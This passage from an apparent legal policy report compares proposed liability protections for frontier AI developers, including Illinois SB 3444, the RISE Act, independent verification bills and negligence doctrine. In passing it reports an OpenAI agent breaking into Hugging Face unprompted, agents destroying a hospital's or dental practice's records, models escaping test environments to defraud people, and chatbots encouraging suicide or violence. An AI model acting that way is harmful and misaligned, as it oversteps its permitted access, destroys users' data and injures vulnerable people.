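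Developers can meet these requirements with little detail. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of each topic, including examples of what the developer "may" do if a model crosses a threshold. A developer could satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it doesn't use any.

To be protected, a developer must have published its safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and not been reckless. News reports mostly left out the requirement to follow the protocol. If a developer promised to test for biological weapons and skipped the test, it would lose the protection. But this requirement ends at release. A developer that promised to monitor its model for misuse, then disbanded the monitoring team a month after launch, would still be protected unless a court found that decision reckless. The wording also doesn't fit models that a developer uses only internally,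 because those are never released.

A developer can skip the protocol and the report if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the new model's abilities or risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. PPC Land (2026) points out that this exemption would especially help companies releasing small updates.

A developer that has written a similar protocol can qualify in two other ways. It can agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which deals with codes of practice. Or it can sign an agreement with a US federal agency that lets the agency examine its frontier models, helps the agency assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and allows the release of information about government evaluations of public models. The developer must certify the federal agreement to the state attorney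 general.

Neither option depends on how well the model performs. A federal agency could find that a model gave dangerous help with pathogens, and the developer would still qualify because it had signed an agreement. The bill also treats either option as compliance with the whole subsection that contains the recklessness exception, so a defendant could argue that signing an agreement protects even a reckless developer. A court would probably reject that reading, but the bill should have ruled it out.

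Developers could also qualify by following a substantially similar framework in another state. Since California already requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, most of the companies that stood to benefit could probably have claimed protection in Illinois without disclosing anything new. That weakens the argument that the disclosure gained would justify the protection.

The bill would give developers only limited legal certainty, because victims of a pandemic or a nationwide cyberattack could sue in other states, under those states' laws. It would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for developers, even if the federal rules included no protection from lawsuits.

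Smaller harms would stay under ordinary law. The hospital that lost $10 million because of an AI agent's error could still sue, and so could the victims of a chemical attack that seriously injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in property damage. If the attack seriously injured one more person, all the victims could lose their claims against a developer that was merely negligent. The developer would therefore have a reason to argue that its model had helped to injure more people.

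### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI supported the bill in April. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from the company's global affairs team, testified for it and warned against inconsistent state requirements that might not make anyone safer. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

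Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local government relations, told Fortune that a good transparency law shouldn't be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anthropic instead supported an early version of SB 315, the Illinois law that now requires audits.

Other critics were harsher. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible," Munis reported. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as Wisor described it, didn't mention the conditions developers would have to meet, so the poll probably overstates opposition to this bill. Even Cunningham told Politico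 in an email that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability, PPC Land reported.

In May, OpenAI's Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* OpenAI explained that it had supported the bill because it would help align state and national safety standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

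This explanation is hard to accept because the bill doesn't require any developer to publish a protocol. It only makes publishing one a condition of the protection. Without the safe harbor, there is almost nothing in the bill to support. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI." Still, the company endorsed SB 315, which is much stricter and gives developers no protection from lawsuits.

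The Illinois Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on May 22 with no vote on record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). A few days later, the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315 (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*). By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly endorsed SB 315 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

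### The RISE Act

The federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, is narrower and better designed. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025. It would give developers immunity from civil liability for errors an AI product makes when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

If a radiologist used an AI tool that missed a tumor, the patient could still sue the radiologist for malpractice, but couldn't sue a developer that had met the bill's conditions. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis denies that this is "blanket immunity." According to the announcement, professionals would still have to check the system's output and stand behind their advice.

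Before deploying the tool, the developer would have to publish two documents and keep them up to date. The first is a *model card*, which describes the model's training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the model cards of the developer's peers. The second is a *model specification*, which sets out the instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the tool's suitable uses, known limitations and failures.

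The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material kind of failure. If it learned on March 1 that the tool often missed tumors in one type of scan, and hadn't updated the documents by May, it would lose its immunity for harm to a patient caused by the missing warning. It would also have no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct. But the 30 days for a new failure start when the developer discovers it, and the bill doesn't require a minimum amount of testing to find failures.

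Disclosure makes more sense here than in SB 3444 because the people who receive it can use it. A radiologist who reads that a tool struggles with certain scans can examine those scans more carefully. A family living near the site of a chemical attack gets no such benefit from a developer's safety protocol.

The RISE Act also leaves the injured person someone else to sue, usually a professional with malpractice insurance. But if the radiologist acted reasonably in trusting the tool, the patient may have no malpractice claim, and the developer would still be immune. The bill might not protect the developer of the dentist's bookkeeping agent, which deleted the practice's records, because although a dentist is a learned professional, bookkeeping isn't obviously a service to a patient.

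The act would provide more legal certainty than SB 3444 because it would override conflicting state-law claims nationwide, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. But according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*, it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, although it was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025.

### The White House recommendation on misuse

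In March 2026 the White House recommended protecting AI developers without requiring them to publish their safety plans. It asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models to break the law. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the recommendations aren't binding. Republicans in Congress also don't all agree with them. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that a draft bill Senator Marsha Blackburn had released two days earlier differed on developers' liability.

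The word "penalize" could refer only to fines or also to damages. If it includes damages, many people harmed by a criminal's misuse of a model couldn't seek compensation from the developer. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, treats the recommendation as a limit on liability in general. The family of a school shooting victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT told the shooter how to use a firearm and when an attack would cause the most casualties. SB 3444 wouldn't block their claim, because it applies only to much larger harms, but the White House proposal might if "penalize" includes damages.

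Existing law gives developers some protection when a criminal misuses their product. The family would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a legal cause of the shooting, and OpenAI could argue that the shooter's decision broke the causal link. Courts often ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. A special rule would help developers most when the misuse was foreseeable, which is also when they could have done the most to prevent it.

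Misuse can be difficult to separate from bad design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot sued its maker, arguing that the chatbot was a defective product. Tran thinks such a claim could survive under the White House proposal, as could a California law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis. A developer could more easily challenge a broader duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards, by arguing that it punishes the developer for what users did. States might respond by writing only narrow safety laws.

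The White House would let states keep enforcing their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that this might not help victims much. In lawsuits over suicide and violence, AI developers have argued that chatbots are services, so product liability law doesn't apply, and that developers owe no duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy. If courts accepted both arguments, some victims would have very little legal recourse even with general laws preserved.

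When Congress has overridden state law, it has usually supplied a federal rule in its place, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Critics writing in Tech Policy Press fear that developers would get the protection first and that Congress might never pass the safety rules. They see this as a repeat of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post.

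The misuse recommendation wouldn't stop California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, because no human told the agent to break in. A separate recommendation that states shouldn't regulate AI development might help OpenAI more, although California is suing under general public nuisance law.

### Lessons from data-breach laws

The closest existing model is a cybersecurity law, Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018. It gives a company an affirmative defense if hackers steal personal information and the victims sue, alleging that the company failed to take reasonable security measures. To qualify, the company must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the CIS Critical Security Controls or, for companies such as hospitals, the federal security rules that already apply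 to them. The program's requirements depend on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.

The defense covers only *tort* claims, meaning claims for wrongful harm such as negligence. A customer can still sue for breach of contract. But a company that qualifies can defeat a negligence claim completely, so people who suffered losses may get nothing.

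Utah passed a similar law in 2021, but a company can't rely on the defense if it knew about a threat, failed to deal with it in a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. A version for AI could withhold protection from developers that ignored their own staff's warnings.

Texas gives much weaker protection in SB 2610, which took effect in September 2025. The law covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees and protects them only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover compensation. To qualify, a business with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password policies and staff training, one with 20 to 99 must adopt a basic set of the CIS controls, and a larger one must follow a full recognized cybersecurity framework.

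In 2024 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader cybersecurity bill, arguing that consumers' data might become less secure if companies got protection from lawsuits for only substantially complying with standards.

There is little evidence about how well these laws work. Ohio's defense has decided few, if any, reported court cases in the eight years since it took effect. Many data-breach lawsuits settle, or fail because the plaintiffs can't show a concrete injury. Those that continue may take years to reach a defense that depends on detailed facts about a company's security. It is also hard to measure whether the law has prevented breaches, because companies don't discover or report every breach, and an Ohio company with customers across the country still has to worry about other states' laws. The Texas law is too new to have produced much evidence.

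Ohio's law therefore shows that a legislature can write such a rule, but not that the rule would work. It is also a better precedent for a strict AI bill than for SB 3444. To be protected, an Ohio company has to follow a framework that outsiders wrote, keep following it after its systems go into use, and prove in court that it did both. SB 3444 would protect an AI developer even if it wrote its own protocol and stopped following it after release. The potential harm is also very different, since a stolen password is usually much easier to recover from than a chemical attack.

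### What publication leaves out

The main objection to this kind of protection is that a developer can publish a plan without following it, and readers of a redacted summary have little chance of finding out. Victims could try to show that the developer broke its plan, but they would need internal records, and a judge might dismiss the case before they got them. If the judge let them obtain the records, the developer would face much of the expensive litigation that the protection was supposed to prevent.

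Supporters can reply that a public promise is still valuable because employees can compare it with what happens at work, researchers can criticize weak tests, and regulators can punish false statements. An OpenAI spokesperson told Politico that the company wanted a consistent framework with penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York. But SB 3444 contains no fines, even for a false certification. California's maximum fine is only 0.1 percent of the smallest property loss that counts as a critical harm.

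The objection that victims would go unpaid is stronger. SB 3444 has no compensation fund and doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Victims could sue the person who made a weapon, but that person would rarely have enough money to compensate them. Victims might also sue a business that was using an AI agent, because the bill protects only companies that train frontier models. That could leave a hospital or an electricity company paying for a mistake that the developer was in a better position to prevent.

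One reasonable argument for capping liability at some very high amount is that no developer could pay for a pandemic anyway, and unlimited liability would bankrupt the company without compensating most victims. But this doesn't justify immunity once the damage reaches $1 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, so a $1 billion judgment would be about 0.1 percent of the company's value.

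The nuclear industry has a better arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits plant operators' liability but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool if damages from an accident exceed that insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to PPC Land. Weil cautions that regulators understand how to prevent nuclear accidents much better than they understand AI, so government money for the largest AI losses would need to come with safety regulation.

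Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time," suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance. This requirement would leave some money for victims and give insurers a reason to estimate the risks realistically. An insurer that might have to pay a billion-dollar claim would probably want to see the test results and monitoring logs, not just the plan on the developer's website.

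## Protection for developers whose programs outsiders have verified

Like an insurer, an *independent verification organization* (IVO) could examine more than a developer's published plan. Several recent bills propose IVOs, private bodies that the government would approve to assess AI systems or developers against safety standards. Under the most developer-friendly of these bills, a developer that passed the assessment would be very hard to sue.

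Supporters of this exchange doubt that juries can judge AI safety. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Years later, jurors with no technical training have to decide whether the developer's filters were good enough. They know the filters failed, which makes the failure look easier to predict than it was. An IVO would examine the same filters before the attack and could compare them with those of other developers.

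Government inspectors could also verify these programs, but the government would have to hire many scarce specialists. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification organizations (IVOs) in several states, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government can't keep up with the technology and that companies can't be trusted to evaluate themselves. A private body could pay specialists more than an agency can, and could replace an outdated test without a formal rulemaking. Since verification would be voluntary under most of these plans, protection from lawsuits is supposed to persuade developers to take part.

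### Dean Ball's proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out the idea in detail. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the paper came out and also spent time as an AI adviser at the White House, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The plan has five parts:

1. A legislature creates a commission. A federal one might include the director of NIST and members whom Congress and the president appoint. A state one might include the attorney general and the heads of public research universities.
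2. The commission licenses several private bodies after checking their technical ability and their independence from the industry. It doesn't tell them which methods to use.
3. A developer may choose one of these bodies and ask it for a certificate. The body checks whether the developer meets its safety and security standards, and audits the developer every year.
4. People harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's models can't sue the developer in tort.
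5. The private body can withdraw the certificate if the developer breaks the rules. The commission can withdraw the private body's license if the body is negligent, and then every developer it certified loses protection.

Ball included the last rule to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If two developers chose the same lax body and one caused a disaster, the other could lose its protection too. But the commission might find this penalty too severe to use. There are only a few frontier developers, and officials might hesitate to expose three of them to lawsuits because a fourth had cheated. The victims of the disaster would also gain nothing unless the loss of protection applied to harms that had already happened.

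The protection would cover only misuse. The hospital couldn't sue a certified developer over the criminal's attack, but it could sue if it was using the developer's agent properly and the agent destroyed its records. Certified developers would still face claims under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes, as well as ordinary claims that any business can face, such as for a fall at its offices.

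People could also still sue a developer over its own use of its models. Ball thinks, for example, that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people. Something similar happened to Hugging Face more than a year later. Under this plan, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI even if OpenAI had been certified.

A certified developer would also lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. *Gross negligence* is extreme carelessness, and in many states a plaintiff can prove it without showing that the defendant knew about the danger. A developer that never ran a biological weapons test its competitors considered routine might therefore lose its protection under Ball's plan but keep it under Illinois SB 3444.

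Ball singles out misuse because AI is becoming a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. An electricity company may have to pay for a fire its badly maintained lines start, but not for crimes its customers commit with electricity. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so Ball worries that courts could treat almost any misuse of AI as foreseeable. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Anthropic and Alibaba. Someone harmed by the agent would find Anthropic the easiest to sue, even if Anthropic had little to do with the harm.

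The comparison with utilities is only partly convincing. An AI model might write a fraudster's script, which a phone company doesn't do. Ball also says developers must take the main responsibility for some safeguards, including monitoring for illicit requests, which makes them look less like bystanders. Utilities also accept heavy regulation as a condition of doing business, whereas an AI developer could decline to take part in Ball's system.

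Ball also objects to how tort law works in practice. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they set no standard for other developers to follow, and juries award very different amounts for similar injuries. Victims receive only about half of the compensation, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs, while about 85 percent of the money in the federal program for vaccine injuries reaches victims. But that comparison supports setting up a compensation fund, which Ball's plan doesn't do. People who couldn't sue the developer would have to try to collect from the criminal.

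Ball also suggests weaker versions. Full protection could apply only up to a set amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. Above that, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no special protection. SB 3444 does roughly the opposite, since its protection starts at $1 billion. Ball's version would be better for victims of a disaster, although he concedes that a neutral third party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit. Legislators could also offer only the presumption, regardless of the size of the harm, but Ball expects that some developers would then not join.

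### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote and Fathom sponsored, originally offered developers much more protection than Ball had proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) says the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a system was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had an affirmative defense unless the misconduct was intentional. The defense would have covered accidents as well as misuse, and businesses that used a certified system could have raised it too.

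The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because intent would be harder to prove if it didn't know about them.

The committee also predicted that certified developers would do only the minimum. That may be too pessimistic, since the certifying bodies were supposed to keep checking systems after release and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. A developer that let its safeguards decay would have risked losing its defense, but only if someone detected the lapse.

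The concerns about independence were more serious. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified to certify AI systems, and that it was one of them. Applicants would have audited their own independence and reported the results to the attorney general. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one body and couldn't have changed any applicant's plan. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it refuses corporate donations, but any organization that competes to certify developers has a reason to please them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

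Business groups also criticized the bill, even though it offered AI companies near immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined, and TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs, argued that a special defense was unnecessary because, if the certifying bodies set good standards, a developer could already tell the jury that it had met them.

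In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it, so it would probably have changed the result of few negligence cases.

The bill stalled later that year, and Fathom told Axios it would return in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection. By January, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), he also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

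The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), dropped all of the liability protection and contains no defense, presumption, cap or immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is the weakest form of liability credit, and ordinary negligence law mostly provided it already. The clause may spare a developer from having to argue that the jury should hear about an audit. A plaintiff could also use the audit, for instance to show that the developer ignored a problem the auditor found.

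The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore largely got what they had asked for in 2025. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and a developer isn't liable just because it failed to meet a standard. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the rules for approving IVOs. A developer can pay the IVO that assesses it, provided the fee is reasonable and doesn't depend on the result. Some developers may still volunteer for assessment to help their reputation. Ball expected a respected certificate to be valuable to companies selling AI to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses.

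### Ohio's presumption and other state experiments

Ohio's House Bill 628, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, still offers protection in return for verification. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license each IVO to check for specific risks, and a developer would get protection only for injuries arising from the risks the IVO had checked. If an IVO had verified that a medical chatbot didn't give dangerous advice about drugs, but hadn't looked at data security, a patient whose records leaked could sue as usual. This narrower protection is a clear improvement on the blanket certificate in the early version of SB 813.

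Where the protection applied, it would be strong. The court would presume that the defendant wasn't liable at all, which seems to cover strict liability claims as well as negligence. To overcome the presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did something on a list and that this caused the injury. The list covers:

- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
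- misleading the IVO to get verified
- breaking promises made to the IVO or conditions of the verification
- failing to tell the IVO about new risks or known weaknesses
- failing to make corrections that the IVO required.

Ordinary negligence isn't on the list. If a developer told the IVO everything and followed all its instructions, but both carelessly missed an obvious danger, the injured person would lose. A victim might also struggle to find out what the developer had told the IVO. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains that IVOs would name the systems they had verified but publish only aggregated results, and could redact trade secrets and other sensitive information.

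The bill does give IVOs a good reason to be strict. The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's license if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, but could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. The rule might also tempt an IVO to deny that the system had caused the harm.

The table shows what would happen to a hospital that lost $10 million because of a developer's ordinary negligence, if an approved private body had certified, verified or audited the developer or its model.

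| Rule | An agent that the hospital was using properly destroyed its records | A criminal used the model to attack the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's full protection | Hospital can sue | Claim barred |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Claim barred | Claim barred |
| SB 813, after the 2025 amendment | Hospital can win with evidence of carelessness | Hospital can win with evidence of carelessness |
| Ohio HB 628 | Claim fails if the IVO verified the model for this risk | Claim fails if the IVO verified the model for this risk |
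| SB 813 as signed | Hospital can sue, and the jury may consider the audit | Hospital can sue, and the jury may consider the audit |

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists three committee hearings in March 2026 but no vote. Supporters who testified included Fathom, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the academic Gillian Hadfield. Hadfield's work with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on competing private regulators inspired much of Ball's plan. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the presumption to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

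In May 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot program in which its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five outside verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a research institute will then evaluate the program and make recommendations. The pilot starts on July 1, 2027, according to the auditing company BABL AI. Virginia opted for a study, with a report due in November 2026. Minnesota legislators also have a bill. Waiting for results seems sensible, since legislators don't yet know how well IVOs can spot a dangerous model or how much access developers will give them.

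### Federal bills that would require verification

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those that broke the rules. It would also require large frontier developers to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff.

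The IVO would check whether the developer was complying with the act and whether its safety framework, governance and risk mitigation were adequate. Illinois auditors, by contrast, don't have to assess the framework's quality. The center would review the IVO's results and could refer problems to the US attorney general.

The committee's summary doesn't mention any protection from private lawsuits. Congress wouldn't need to offer it as an incentive, because large developers would have to hire an IVO anyway. This weakens the argument that developers need protection in return for letting outsiders in. Illinois requires audits without offering any protection, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June, calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for the government to block the release of any that failed. A supporter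 of liability protection could instead argue that a verified developer deserves it, or that the threat of lawsuits holds back useful AI.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would also rely on verification bodies. Either bill's effect on tort claims would depend largely on how it treated state law, because most tort law comes from the states. If Congress barred states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones, a developer could argue, as medical device makers have done successfully, that a jury verdict against it amounted to an additional state requirement.

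### Medical devices and anti-terrorism technology

A 1976 federal law prevents states from adding to or departing from federal requirements for the safety and effectiveness of medical devices. The Supreme Court has applied this law differently to injured patients' claims depending on how thoroughly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the device.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued the maker of her pacemaker after it failed. The FDA had allowed it onto the market as "substantially equivalent" to older devices, after a type of review that took an average of 20 hours. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead, reasoning that the FDA had looked mainly at whether the pacemaker resembled older devices and hadn't found that its design was safe.

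*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a man's artery during surgery. The FDA had put the catheter through its full approval process, which took an average of 1,200 hours and required reasonable assurance that a device was safe and effective. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that federal law blocked the negligence and strict liability claims in the case. Patients can still sue over a fully approved device if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, shared some of Ball's doubts about juries, pointing out that they see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

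If an IVO confirmed only that a developer had followed its own framework, its review would be closer to the quick one in *Lohr*. Even a very thorough IVO would differ from the FDA in *Riegel*. The FDA is a public agency, and a manufacturer can't switch to a more lenient one. The FDA also approves a particular design for particular uses, and the manufacturer generally needs permission for changes that affect safety. An AI model has far more uses than a medical device, and Ball notes that developers update models almost every week. A certificate issued in March might therefore be weak evidence about the model that injured someone in June.

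Congress made a more direct exchange of legal protection for outside review in the SAFETY Act of 2002. After the September 11 attacks, some companies were reluctant to sell anti-terrorism technology because a single failure could bring ruinous lawsuits. The act lets them ask the Department of Homeland Security to review their products for one of two levels of liability protection, which apply only to claims arising from an act of terrorism.

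At the first level, called *designation*, the seller must carry as much liability insurance as the department requires. The seller can't owe more than that amount, and it can't owe punitive damages. If the department required $50 million of insurance for an airport scanner, and the scanner missed a bomb that caused $200 million in losses, the victims could collect at most $50 million from the seller.

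The second level, *certification*, requires a further review of whether the product works as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. If the product passes, the court presumes that the seller has a complete defense. Victims can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave the department information. Victims may therefore recover nothing from a seller whose product passed the more thorough review.

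For AI, designation looks like the better model. Legislators could require a verified developer to carry several billion dollars of insurance and cap its liability for misuse at that amount. Unlike Ball's full protection, this would let victims collect damages, and the developer would know the most it could owe.

But courts have barely tested the SAFETY Act. In 2018 the hotel company MGM Resorts asked federal judges to rule that the act protected it from claims over the mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert the year before. MGM argued that it was protected because its security contractor's services were certified under the act. The government hadn't declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled with the victims for $800 million before any judge decided whether the protection applied.

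## No special credit: ordinary negligence and strict liability

Many lawyers and legislators would give AI developers none of these protections. Some think ordinary negligence law already gives an oversight program the right amount of weight, as evidence of care. Others want developers to pay for the harm their systems cause however careful they were. Under that rule, a program would help a developer mainly by preventing accidents.

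### How courts treat common practice and safety rules

In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug company regularly supplied receivers, so the owner could say it had followed the practice of most of the industry. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tugs responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device, and that the courts must decide what care requires.

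The same reasoning could apply to the handful of companies that build frontier models. If none of them tested for destructive commands, a developer whose agent deleted a hospital's records couldn't win just by showing that its competitors didn't test either. The hospital would still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test, given what it cost and the harm it could prevent.

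The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarizes such rules in its Restatements, which courts often follow although they aren't binding. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, whether a company followed its industry's custom is evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but doesn't settle the question. Obeying a safety statute is also evidence of reasonable care but doesn't rule out negligence. A company that breaks such a statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim.

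This difference could matter under the state laws on frontier AI. A developer that follows its own safety framework would only help its case in court, but one that ignores the framework violates California's law, and a victim could argue that the violation proves negligence. That argument might fail because the act lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, so a judge may doubt that legislators wanted a violation to decide private lawsuits. The violation might also have had nothing to do with the accident.

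Medicine is the main exception to the rule on custom. In many states, a doctor who followed customary medical practice isn't negligent. A few legal scholars have proposed a professional standard of care for AI developers, modeled on medical malpractice. If courts also adopted medicine's rule on custom, a developer could defend itself by showing that its oversight program matched its competitors'. Courts would then have created a strong liability credit without any legislation.

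Voluntary standards can also affect a lawsuit. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, expect courts to treat the practices in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as reasonable, because NIST has a reputation for fairness and consulted widely. NIST suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a generative AI system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company without such a plan breaches its duty of care and would be liable for any damage that follows.

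That conclusion goes too far. NIST lets organizations apply the framework as suits their needs and resources, so a jury might excuse a developer that controlled the risk in another way. The victim would also have to prove that a plan would have prevented the harm. Still, a developer that ignored well-known guidance would have to explain why, even though no law required it to follow that guidance.

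Developers already rely on their oversight programs in court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to the complaint, the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a competing Google model. OpenAI replied that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests on users' mental health, and cited its published safety scorecard. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury can weigh both the scorecard and the alleged rush when deciding how careful OpenAI was.

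### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Many scholars of AI liability would replace or supplement negligence with a stricter standard. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues for keeping negligence as the foundation, with some changes.

One main reason is that negligence covers almost anything a developer might do carelessly. Product liability generally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product, so it wouldn't apply if a thief stole a model's weights from a badly secured server and used them to kill people, or if a model that a developer used only internally escaped. OpenAI hadn't sold anyone the agent that broke into Hugging Face, so product liability law would probably be little use to Hugging Face.

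Negligence law mostly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and usually doesn't cover purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging anything, but leaves the company spending a lot of money to investigate and protect itself. Current tort law offers no remedy for this. If Hugging Face's losses were mostly of this kind, it might struggle to recover them however careless OpenAI had been.

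Ramakrishnan would have courts recognize a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them, such as fraud. New York's highest court took a similar step in 2023, when it let the victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision even though their losses were purely financial. To cover the database example, a court could borrow from the federal law against computer hacking. The court would also have to extend the duty to unreleased agents, or Hugging Face still couldn't rely on it.

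The second change concerns proof. Suppose a chatbot tells a clearly delusional user that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he attacks her. She would probably find evidence of carelessness in the developer's files eventually, but the search might take years and cost so much that she settles for little or never sues. Courts have long had a rule for accidents that "speak for themselves". In the classic English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and he didn't have to show how the workers had been careless.

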